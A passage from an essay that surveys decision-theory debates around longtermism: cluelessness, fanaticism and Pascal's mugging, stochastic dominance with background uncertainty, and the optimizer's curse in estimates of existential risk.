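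Hutchinson's objection applies more strongly to other galaxies because they are so far away. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a faster probe could leave up to 25,000 years after one travelling at 99% of the speed of light and still arrive first. If the first probe travelled at 99.9%, the faster one could still leave up to about 2,500 years later.

MacAskill estimates that an advanced civilisation would need only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. If such probes are developed soon after advanced AI, there may be little time to claim anything with slower ones.

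Being overtaken also matters less if the same group launches the faster probe. Sandberg (2018) found in *Space races* that when two groups compete to settle the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. He also found that it helps to settle nearby space slowly first, to gather resources for faster and longer journeys. If overtaking is possible, the outcome would then be decided when one group gains more resources than its rivals, rather than at the first launch. Rules for sharing the solar system's resources would therefore influence the outcome more than the values of the first crew to leave it.

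A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubted that even a large lead within the solar system would give one group permanent dominance, citing natural hazards such as radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets. These problems are serious for today's engineers but may not be for a civilisation that can send probes to other galaxies.

### Lasting effects that could be good or bad

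Even a permanent effect gives no guidance if nobody can tell whether it is good or bad. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. *Persistent Path-Dependence* treats immortality as a likely cause of lock-in and warns about dictators who never die. The critical post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that immortality would shape the future but finds it unclear whether the effect would be good or bad. For example, immortals might learn from their mistakes better than mortals do and become far wiser in the long run.

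Some uncertainty about the distant future need not affect decisions. Holding a door open for a stranger may change which children are born in later generations, and one of them might become a tyrant. But it is just as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth, so the two possibilities cancel out. Immortality is harder to judge because there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Someone might put the chance that it improves the future anywhere between 40% and 70%. If the possible gain and the possible loss are both 10 units, the expected value is anywhere between −2 and +4, and maximising expected value gives no answer.

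Tarsney's model assumes that people can give exact probabilities, and he suspects the case for longtermism would be harder to make without that assumption. He also thinks we are limited mainly by our knowledge, not our power. Someone who knew the objective chances of every result of every action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders and include enough correct predictions and new theorems to persuade them to follow it.

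Whether survival is good or bad overall is also uncertain. Tarsney considers whether civilisations might last for a very long time but keep moving between good and bad conditions, so that saving one would have a permanent effect worth almost nothing on average. He doubts this, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. That is a fair reply to the worry that survival is worth nothing, but it doesn't show that the average is above zero. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Hutchinson's post, found it "incredibly uncertain" whether reducing extinction risk does good on balance.

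Matthew Rendall, another commenter, suggested that some longtermists may doubt the value of survival because they think most wild animals have lives not worth living. If that is true, a disaster that killed only humans could be the worst outcome, since it would remove the one species able to help the others. Hutchinson answered that she would be surprised if people spread wild animal suffering through the galaxies in its present form. She took the danger of vast future suffering more seriously, but thought the best arguments for it were more about misaligned AI than about humans in power.

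Cluelessness is usually a bigger problem for steering the future than for ensuring survival. The case for preventing extinction depends on believing that the future is good on average, and better than whatever would replace it. Someone who wants to shape the law on digital minds needs to know which law would be better and how later generations would react to it. But there is more to gain from steering when the value of survival is more doubtful.

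Suppose humanity is certain to survive unless some disaster strikes, and its future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. The expected value is 20, so preventing a 1% risk of extinction gains 0.2. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one gains 2, ten times as much. If the two futures are equally likely, preventing extinction gains nothing, while the shift still gains 2. These figures assume that people know how to improve the odds. If they have a 55% chance of improving the odds by one point and a 45% chance of worsening them by the same amount, the expected gain falls from 2 to 0.2, the same as the gain from preventing the extinction risk in the 60% case.

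Cluelessness about long-run effects weakens the case for some attempts to steer the future more than others. Most people can be much more than 55% confident that preventing a permanent dictatorship run by a sadist would be an improvement. It is much harder to be confident about whether the world would be better in a million years if the United States led it now than if China did.

One response is to delay permanent decisions until people understand them better. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests treaties on digital rights and space resources that lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming or settling other worlds. These measures don't require anyone to know today which values are best. But a delay can do harm if only the more careful countries obey the ban. A reckless country could use the time to gather the resources that, on Sandberg's account, would let it shut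 out everyone else.

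## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

All the calculations so far produce an expected value, and some very large expected values come from outcomes that will almost certainly never happen. Bostrom's 2009 story "Pascal's mugging" shows how strange it can be to act on them. An unarmed man stops you in the street and asks for your wallet, promising to come back tomorrow and use superhuman powers to give you an enormous reward. You don't believe him, so he raises the reward. If you maximise expected value and think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth, you should hand over the wallet once he promises something worth more than a quadrillion wallets.

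You could refuse him if you thought a reward ten times as large was always at most a tenth as likely. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, finds it rather implausible that our beliefs should always work this way. A man who can name any number he likes gives you a reason to trust his larger promises less, but it is hard to see why your trust should fall that fast every time.

Fanaticism is the more general thesis that any sure good, however great, is worth giving up for any chance above zero, however small, of a large enough good. A matching claim about harms says that you should accept a terrible outcome for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no limits must accept both. A fanatic could still keep the wallet if she thought the chance of a reward shrank faster than the reward grew.

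### Whether the charge fits

Critics often compare work on extinction risk to Pascal's mugging. People who worry about AI reply that they aren't talking about tiny probabilities. Many of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and nobody would call it fanatical to leave a building with a 10% chance of collapsing.

The critics are instead referring to how much a single gift changes the chance of extinction. At the rate Tarsney uses for biosecurity, a $25,000 gift lowers that chance by one in a trillion. If a gift to AI safety work achieves the same reduction, and the chance of extinction is 10%, the gift lowers it to 9.9999999999%.

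Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that in nearly every practical case the probabilities themselves are ordinary, and only the difference an action makes to them is tiny. For example, a candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without a particular person's vote, and that vote raises the chance very slightly. Tarsney expects people who dislike betting on a tiny chance to dislike paying for a tiny shift just as much. That seems right, since in both cases the money will almost certainly make no difference.

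Pooling many small efforts can answer the charge of fanaticism, but only if together they greatly reduce the risk. Suppose governments could halve a 10% risk of extinction from AI by spending a trillion dollars. That would be a one in twenty chance of saving everyone, which few people would call a long shot, and each donor could see their gift as a share of that effort. The charge is stronger against biosecurity on Tarsney's cautious figures, because spending the full $250 billion lowers the chance of extinction by only one in 100,000. If vitamin A supplements kept saving a life for every $3,500 at that scale, the same money would save about 71 million people.

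### A chain of good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. The person accepts, and the devil keeps offering new tickets, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999.

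| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 2,302 | 10²³⁰² | 10% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good, but together they exchange a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain options has one of three unattractive implications. A "reckless" theory implies that the whole chain of trades is worth making, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A "timid" theory implies that some trade is not worth making even if the chance falls only slightly and the prize becomes a trillion times larger. The third kind of theory implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

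A timid person has to refuse a trade at some point, and no point looks special. Someone who refuses the 694th trade turns down ten times as many years to avoid lowering the chance of success from about 50% to 49.95%. The chain of trades is a good argument that everyone must accept something odd, but Beckstead and Thomas don't conclude from it that fanaticism is the least odd choice.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, does draw that conclusion. He thinks fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the consequences of rejecting it, which include extreme sensitivity to tiny differences in probability and choices that depend on distant events we can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.

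To see how ancient Egypt could matter, suppose a woman avoids fanaticism by putting a ceiling on value. She rates a world by V/(V + 100), where V is the number of good lives it ever contains, in billions. The rating approaches 1 as V grows but always stays below it. She can either add a billion good lives for certain or take a 1-in-60 chance of adding 100 billion.

| Good lives in the past | Rise in the rating from the sure option | Expected rise from the gamble |
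|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |
| 100 billion | 0.0025 | 0.0028 |

She should choose the sure option if the past contained 10 billion good lives, and the gamble if it contained 100 billion. She might therefore have to study how many people lived in ancient Egypt, and how happy they were, before giving to charity. Someone who maximised the expected number of good lives would choose the gamble in both cases.

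### Each person's chances

In his 2026 book, Tarsney describes another argument for fanaticism, which he finds more compelling than the chain of trades but ultimately rejects. Suppose that adding a million happy people to a bad world would make it better than some good world. Suppose also that someone in the bad world rolls a 1,000-sided die, and each number would bring a different million happy people into existence. Whatever number comes up, the result is better than the good world.

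In a second lottery, all 1,000 groups exist if the die shows 1, and none exists otherwise. Each possible person still has one chance in 1,000 of a happy life. If only each person's chances matter, the two lotteries are equally good. A one in 1,000 chance of adding a billion happy people to the bad world is then better than the good world for certain. Using a die with more sides makes the chance as small as you like.

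Tarsney replies that it can be reasonable to care about how outcomes are spread across the possibilities, as well as about each person's chances. In his example, a black hole will destroy life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spaceships. The first ship works only if one theory of physics is true, and the second works only if a rival, equally likely theory is true. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, but if the second is true, we are probably alone.

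Everyone has the same chances whichever ship humanity builds. But with the second ship, intelligent life very probably survives somewhere, either because the ship works or because other civilisations exist. With the first, the universe has about an even chance of ending up with no intelligent life. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer the second ship, even at some extra cost. Most people would probably agree, and anyone who does can reject the step in which the two lotteries are equally good.

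### A prize better than any prize

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that its consequences are very hard to accept. Tarsney imagines humanity choosing between hundreds of millions of years of guaranteed peace and happiness and a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of something even better, where everyone dies at once if the gamble fails. If fanaticism is true, some possible prize would make the gamble the right choice.

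A less intuitive objection starts from the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle from the eighteenth century. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. Suppose the game saves two lives if tails comes up on the first flip, four if it first comes up on the second, eight on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum is infinite, though every possible outcome of the game saves only a finite number of lives. Someone who maximises the expected number of lives saved would therefore trade any prize she won for a new ticket.

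Tarsney uses this to build a money pump, a series of choices that leaves a person worse off than she could have been. The table shows a version with three tickets. Tickets A and B depend on the same blue coin, while ticket C depends on a green one.

| First tails on flip | Ticket A | Ticket B | Ticket C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 lives | 4 lives | 2 lives |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
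| Each later flip | doubles | doubles | doubles |

Ticket A always saves twice as many lives as ticket B. But anyone who takes A will see the result and can then exchange the prize for ticket C. A fanatic knows she will make the exchange, because C has infinite expected value and her prize from A will be finite. Her first choice is therefore between B and C, and she takes B. She saves half as many lives as she would have by taking A and keeping the prize.

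She could promise herself at the start that she will keep A's prize. Tarsney doubts that an earlier promise should overrule what she reasonably prefers when the time comes. A fanatic could also accept the result as an unfortunate feature of an impossible game. The money pump works only with an endless list of ever larger prizes, which no donor faces. It is good evidence that fanaticism can't be right in every possible case, but it doesn't show that a donor should refuse any particular long shot.

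### Ignoring small probabilities

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the idea in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended it.

If a rule ignores every possibility less likely than one in a million, what it ignores depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. Someone could split a 1% risk of a flood into 100,000 risks of one in ten million each by listing enough different water levels and arrival times, and the rule would then ignore the flood. A better version, known as tail discounting, ignores only the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a total probability of, say, 0.01%.

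Tail discounting lets us ignore the mugger's offer, because the reward would be among the best 0.01% of outcomes, but it does much less to weaken the case for reducing extinction risk. If the chance of extinction is 10%, it is far too large to discount, and a gift that lowers it by one in a trillion changes the part of the range of outcomes where the rule still maximises expected value. Adopting tail discounting would therefore make no difference to the case for giving to AI safety.

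Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, lists money pumps among the arguments against fanaticism, but they work against tail discounting too. The philosopher Jacob Barrett, who defends a moderate attitude to tiny probabilities, similarly argues that some arguments for fanaticism defeat only the cruder moderate views, and that fanatics face the remaining problems as well. This is a fair defence against the claim that consistency forces everyone to be a fanatic, but moderates must still decide which probabilities are too small to matter.

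### A ceiling on value

Another option is bounded utility, which the woman who rated worlds by V/(V + 100) was using. One drawback is that she had to know about ancient Egypt. Another is that it makes her extremely cautious near the upper bound, where no improvement is worth even a small risk. Tarsney also points out that it may not stop her from favouring long shots.

Suppose she has $3,500 and believes that 100 billion good lives have been lived so far. She thinks there is a 1% chance that humanity dies out soon, in which case her rating of the world will be about 0.5. If humanity survives and there are 10¹⁷ more lives, the rating will be almost 1, which is the maximum. Saving one life now would barely raise it in that case, so saving a life matters to her mainly if humanity dies out soon.

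If a life saved counts as one more good life, vitamin A supplements raise her expected rating by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. At Tarsney's rate, spending the money on biosecurity lowers the chance of extinction by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ and raises her expected rating by 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. So she should still choose biosecurity, though its advantage is a factor of nearly three instead of 14,000.

### Going round in circles

Rejecting all such long shots requires a stronger rule, which also covers small differences between ordinary probabilities. For example, someone might always prefer saving 1,000 lives for certain to shifting a one in a million chance from any outcome to a better one, however much better. Many people would find this preference sensible. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that any rule of this kind conflicts with very modest principles of rational choice.

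Suppose a lottery with a million equally likely numbers will save a billion lives whichever number comes up. The woman is offered 1,000 more lives saved in every case if she gives up a billion lives when number 1 comes up. She accepts under her rule, because saving 1,000 lives for certain outweighs any loss that has only a one in a million chance. She then gets the same offer for number 2, and so on through all the numbers.

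After a million trades, she has gained a billion lives (1,000 × 1,000,000) and lost a billion in every case. She is back where she started, though she thought each trade was an improvement. If she had paid a penny for each trade, she would now be $10,000 poorer.

She could reply that nobody will ever offer her a million such trades. Tarsney agrees that the length of the cycle makes it less worrying in practice, but he still thinks it is unacceptable for a rule to rank an option above itself through a series of improvements. This is a strong objection to requiring everyone to follow the rule, but a weaker one to a donor who uses it as a rough habit and would abandon it if she noticed herself going in a circle.

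### What rationality permits

Tarsney finds serious problems on both sides and concludes in his 2026 book that rationality permits several attitudes. People may maximise expected value across an enormous range of outcomes, as long as they would stop at some point. They may also set an upper limit on value, or have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure things. But rationality does not permit them to be fanatics in every possible case, or to follow a rule that makes them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

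This seems to leave a donor free to do almost anything, but Tarsney thinks one further principle, which hardly anyone disputes, gives much more guidance than it first appears to.

The principle is that you should never choose an option that another stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. In Tarsney's example, you choose between two tickets before a fair coin is flipped. The heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails.

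| Chance of winning at least… | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $2 | 0% | 50% |

The tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket, even though the heads ticket pays more when the coin lands heads. Caution is no reason to choose the heads ticket because, whatever the amount, that ticket is no more likely to pay at least that much.

This principle rarely settles a hard choice by itself. If one option saves one life for certain and another has a 50% chance of saving 1,000, neither dominates, because the first gives a better chance of saving at least one life and the second gives a better chance of saving at least two.

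### How uncertainty about everything else matters

The comparison changes if people care about the total value of the world, because they know very little about that total. They face background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the amount of value their choices cannot affect, such as the value of the lives of past people and animals, or of any civilisations too far away to reach.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney compares doing nothing with a gamble that has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Without background uncertainty, neither option dominates, because doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a loss.

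Now suppose that nobody knows the value of the rest of the world, and pick any target for the total. If the rest of the world falls short of the target by up to two lives, the total reaches the target if the gamble succeeds. If the rest of the world is above the target by less than one life, the total drops below the target if the gamble fails. If all totals near the target are about equally likely, the gamble is twice as likely to help as to harm. It then improves the chance of reaching any given target, so it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

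This works only if the probabilities of extreme totals fall off slowly enough, and in a bell curve they fall too fast. Far down on its lower side, slightly higher totals are many times more likely than slightly lower ones, so the gamble would be more likely to spoil a result just above the target than to rescue one just below it. Tarsney gives several reasons to think that, given our actual uncertainty, the probabilities fall more slowly. For instance, we know of no upper limit on the size of the universe. And if you think there is even a small chance that a slowly falling distribution is correct, your overall distribution falls slowly too.

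He proves that, given enough background uncertainty of this kind, any option with a higher expected value also stochastically dominates the alternative. The amount needed depends on the gamble. The table compares doing nothing with two gambles, each with a 50% chance of causing one death. It assumes a 95% chance that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives.

| If the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for stochastic dominance |
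|---|---|---|
| It saves 2 lives | 25% | 25.2% |
| It saves 2,000 lives | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The two requirements are almost the same for the ordinary gamble, but the long shot has to be twelve times as likely to succeed before it dominates.

A similar calculation applies when a donor can either save s lives for certain or take a very small chance p of an astronomically good result. Tarsney finds that the long shot dominates if p is above roughly

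s / (interquartile range of the background)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of a distribution. For a target near the middle, the sure option makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short by less than s, which has a probability of about s/(2 × interquartile range). The long shot makes the difference if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by any amount, which has a probability of about p/2. Setting these probabilities equal gives the threshold.

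If the donor can save ten lives and the interquartile range is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in 100 million. The formula doesn't include the size of the prize because, once the prize is far larger than the interquartile range, increasing it further has almost no effect. If the probability is below the threshold, the mugger can't make the long shot compulsory, even by promising 10⁵² lives.

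### One life or a smaller chance of extinction

Tarsney applies this result to a donor with $3,500, enough to save one life through vitamin A supplements. To find the threshold, he needs the interquartile range of the background. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and since we can't be sure how good their lives were on average, uncertainty about past humans alone amounts to billions of lives. Vastly more animals have lived, and even if a typical vertebrate matters only a ten-thousandth as much as a person, he thinks we can safely put the range at 10¹⁴ human lives or more. Dividing one life by 10¹⁴ gives a threshold of 10⁻¹⁴.

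Tarsney compares this with two estimates of how much the same $3,500 could reduce the risk of extinction. One is his own cautious figure for biosecurity. The other uses a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower the risk by one percentage point. Preventing extinction might not lead to an astronomically good future, so Tarsney gives that outcome only a one in a hundred chance.

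| | Cautious estimate | Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of extinction from $3,500 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chance that the gift secures an astronomically good future | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Threshold | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Result | about 7 times too low | 350 times higher than it needs to be |

The donor may choose either option on the cautious estimate, but on Todd's she has to choose extinction risk, whatever her attitude to long shots. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would very probably favour the second answer. Even a 1% chance that Todd is right gives the gift about a 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of success, which is above the threshold.

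A larger gift doesn't change the result, as long as each extra dollar is equally effective. With $3.5 million, the donor could save 1,000 lives, which makes the threshold 1,000 times higher, but the gift would also lower the chance of extinction by 1,000 times as much. The result therefore depends on how much the donor could lower the chance of extinction for each life she could save instead, not on whether that probability is tiny in itself.

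The comparison depends on how much animals matter. If only humans counted, and the interquartile range were ten billion lives, the threshold would be 10⁻¹⁰, and even Todd's estimate would be nearly 30 times too low. Uncertainty about distant civilisations could make the range much wider than 10¹⁴, which would strengthen the case for preventing extinction. But if the universe contains infinitely many people, it is unclear how to add up its value, and Tarsney leaves that problem open.

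His proof also assumes that the value of the background is independent of the value of the donor's success, but the two may be connected. Suppose we don't know whether digital minds can be conscious. If they can't, a future full of them would be worth little, and so would any distant civilisations made up of them. It is hard to say how far such connections would move the threshold, but the cautious estimate misses it by a factor of only seven, so even a moderate change could matter.

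It may also seem absurd that a donor's duty to prevent extinction could depend on how many fish lived in the Jurassic and how they felt. Wilkinson makes a similar complaint about ancient Egypt, and it applies to Tarsney's view too. A donor who knew exactly how much value the rest of the world contained could choose vitamin A, while one who knew very little might have to choose biosecurity. The best defence is that biosecurity gives the second donor a better chance of reaching any given total, so if she cares only about the total, she has no reason to choose vitamin A.

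Some donors care more about the difference they make than about the total. They want to know that their money saved someone, and uncertainty about prehistoric fish doesn't affect that. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney answers that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, whoever causes it. Many donors would accept this on reflection, since a child who survives is no worse off if someone else paid for the supplements. But a donor who rejects it can also reject the result of the $3,500 comparison.

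### The unwitting carrier

Below the threshold, Tarsney's view permits a choice that maximising expected value might forbid. There is always a tiny chance that you are carrying a new pathogen that could kill everyone, and that humanity's survival depends on whether you pass it on. Tarsney asks whether you should therefore give up restaurants and concerts and wear full protective equipment to work.

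Suppose these precautions required you to give up the equivalent of a tenth of a life and lowered the chance of extinction by 10⁻²⁰. Both numbers are invented, and whether anyone can estimate such a small chance is a separate problem. If the future could hold 10⁵² lives, the precautions would save 10³² lives in expectation, and someone who maximised expected value would have to take them. But with an interquartile range of 10¹⁴ lives, the threshold for giving up a tenth of a life is a 10⁻¹⁵ reduction in the chance of extinction. The precautions fall short of that by a factor of 100,000. You may therefore go to the concert, though it would also be rational to stay at home.

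If the future instead holds 10¹⁷ lives, the precautions would save only a thousandth of a life in expectation, and even someone who maximised expected value would go to the concert.

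## Objections to acting on speculative probabilities

Nobody could measure the 10⁻²⁰ in the concert example, and critics say much the same about the probabilities that donors and governments use. They think these numbers are often too high or too easy to make up. Someone willing to bet on any long shot could agree, because the objection is to the numbers that go into the calculation.

### The largest of many estimates

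A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. One box is accurately marked 50. The estimates on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest is 60. All nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, so the box marked 60 looks best only because its estimate has the largest upward error.

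Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest of them tends to be too high. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of the typical error), and with 30 options it is too high by about two. This overestimate shrinks when the options really do differ a lot, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures confirmed.

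Estimates of extinction risk are often wrong by a large factor. If 30 threats were equally dangerous and the typical estimate was ten times too high or too low, the highest estimate would be about a hundred times too high.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats by their estimated chance of causing human extinction. Every threat has at least a 1 in 10 million chance, and threats at least ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common. The researcher's estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth about two thirds of the time. In a typical run, the top-ranked threat appears to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity, but its true chance is more than 50,000 times lower. The assumed error is large, but real estimates also vary widely. On some survey questions, titotal notes, the highest estimate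 is about 100 billion times the lowest. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the same blogger, explains that such estimates are hugely uncertain because past data are mostly unreliable for disasters on this scale.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. They imply that only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability of 1% or more, so a list of 100 threats has about a one in 1,000 chance of including one that likely. A researcher who reports a 1% risk is therefore almost certain to be wrong before anyone looks at the evidence. titotal chose this distribution because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow it, but admits that this is a weak reason, since each of those records covers one kind of event and the simulation compares different kinds of danger. When a commenter objected to the settings, titotal tried a run with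 smaller errors and more variation among the true risks, and the typical overestimate fell to a factor of a little over 100.

The headline figure is also a median, whereas expected value calculations should use the average. Under the original assumptions, a threat with an estimate of 1% has a median true probability of about 1 in 3 million, but an average of about 1 in 85,000, because a few of the threats with that estimate really are dangerous. Measured against the average, the 1% estimate is still about 850 times too high.

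### Shrinking an estimate

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, the belief one held before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior. In this invented example, the prior is that a typical threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, give or take a factor of ten.

| | Well-studied threat | Speculative threat |
|---|---|---|
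| Estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Typical error in the estimate | a factor of 3 | a factor of 100 |
| Weight on the estimate | 80% | 20% |
| Median after shrinking | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Average after shrinking | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,900 |

The weights apply to powers of ten. The well-studied estimate is two powers of ten above the prior, so the adjusted estimate is 80% of the way from the prior to that estimate, which raises it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³·⁴. The speculative threat initially seemed a hundred times as dangerous, but after adjustment it is slightly less dangerous on average. Ord also estimates that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, so the size of that gap alone doesn't show which risk is greater.

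But the prior can't settle it either. If the typical threat had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the speculative one would again be more dangerous, by a factor of about three on average. Gelman (2026) recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that both his own paper and Smith and Winkler's used hierarchical models, which can be used to estimate from a whole group of options how much their true values differ. A charity evaluator can do this with results from past trials, but nobody has a comparable record of extinctions.

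In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel accepts that people worry most about the dangers they find hardest to analyse, but argues that this can be rational. In his example, two slot machines each have a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. One has a model number, so you ring the manufacturer and will probably learn that it never pays. The other has no markings, so your estimate for it stays at 10%, which makes it the better one to play. Similarly, research may have ruled out extinction from overpopulation while leaving the danger from AI unclear.

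Titotal's simulated researcher reports raw estimates, but Garfinkel's 10% is a credence that already includes the prior, so shrinking it again would apply the same correction twice. The dispute is therefore about whether people who say 10% have already made that correction, which one commenter on Garfinkel's post doubted. If 99 out of 100 frightening ideas turn out to have at most a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the other one is certain to, the right starting credence is about 2%.

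### The naming game

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (October 2025), Chappell argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever happens in the other 99% of cases. One of the papers he criticized was *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". Chappell is right that Thorstad needed to show more than that, because a hypothesis that is probably false can still account for most of an expected value.

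Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which people who lack evidence for a bold claim about the future give it a modest probability and rely on the size of the stakes to make it important. He objects that anyone can play this "naming game". His example is the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. If bold claims deserve a 1% probability by default, so does this one, and it would cancel out a hopeful claim with equal stakes. At most a hundred mutually exclusive claims can each have a 1% probability, and people can invent far more than a hundred, so most must have much lower probabilities.

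The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims. In the form that supports the largest values, existential risk is 10% to 20% this century, starts to fall within a few centuries, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then stays low for a million years or longer. Someone who gives each of these four claims a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives the whole hypothesis a 0.16% chance, or one in 625. That is still well above the one in 14,000 at which Tarsney's biosecurity programme matched vitamin A.

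Thorstad makes a stronger point about using the gambit repeatedly. Each claim given a 1% chance of being true divides the expected value by 100. Biosecurity began with a 14,000-fold advantage over vitamin A, so one claim leaves it 140 times better, a second leaves it 1.4 times better, and a third makes it far worse. Someone who starts from Bostrom's 10⁵² lives could do this 19 times and still come out ahead, which may be a reason to distrust that starting point.

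Mathers replied to Thorstad that the carols were a poor comparison. Risk could be high for a while and then fall in many ways, and people have a lasting reason to bring that about because they don't want to die, whereas hardly anyone will ever want the carols. Chappell also denied that he had been arguing for any particular probability, and wrote that Thorstad couldn't assume his own low starting credence needed no defence. The best reply to the naming game is that a hypothesis deserves more than a trivial probability when someone can describe how it would come true and who would want it to. Shulman's list of safeguards provides such a description for the time of perils, but it doesn't show that the right figure is 1% rather than 0.01%.

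It can be hard to tell which of two people is overconfident. A commenter on Chappell's essay, tobycrisford, objected that a 10% credence in a very long future commits a person to thinking that extinction in some distant century is almost impossible. He later withdrew the objection. If humanity has survived for N centuries, a risk of about 1/N in the next one seems a modest estimate. But if the risk keeps falling in this way, the expected length of a future with no upper limit is infinite.

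However, the sum grows so slowly that this makes little difference over a limited period. If humanity survives this century and then faces a risk of 1/N in the Nth century, counting this one as the first, it can expect only about 16 more centuries over the next billion years. If the risk in each later century is half that, it can expect about 7,000. Two people could therefore differ by a factor of two about the risk per century, without either sounding overconfident, and so differ by a factor of more than 400 about the value of surviving this one.

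### When the analysis may be wrong

Very low estimates have the opposite problem. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the part after the plus sign is one in a million. The overall chance is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

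Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had left out the decay of one type of lithium.

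A safety study of one American particle collider put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure that a theory of black holes, or even their own arithmetic, is correct.

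The American study was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had run for five years before Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark corrected this. Their new limit was one in a trillion per year, lower than the old one, so the danger was no greater than first reported.

The formula therefore doesn't justify any particular number. With the report's estimate of one in a billion and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the overall chance of catastrophe is two in a billion if the chance given a flaw is one in a million, but one in 10,000 if the chance given a flaw is one in ten. Hardly anyone could say which is right. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it safe. They answer that there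 is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

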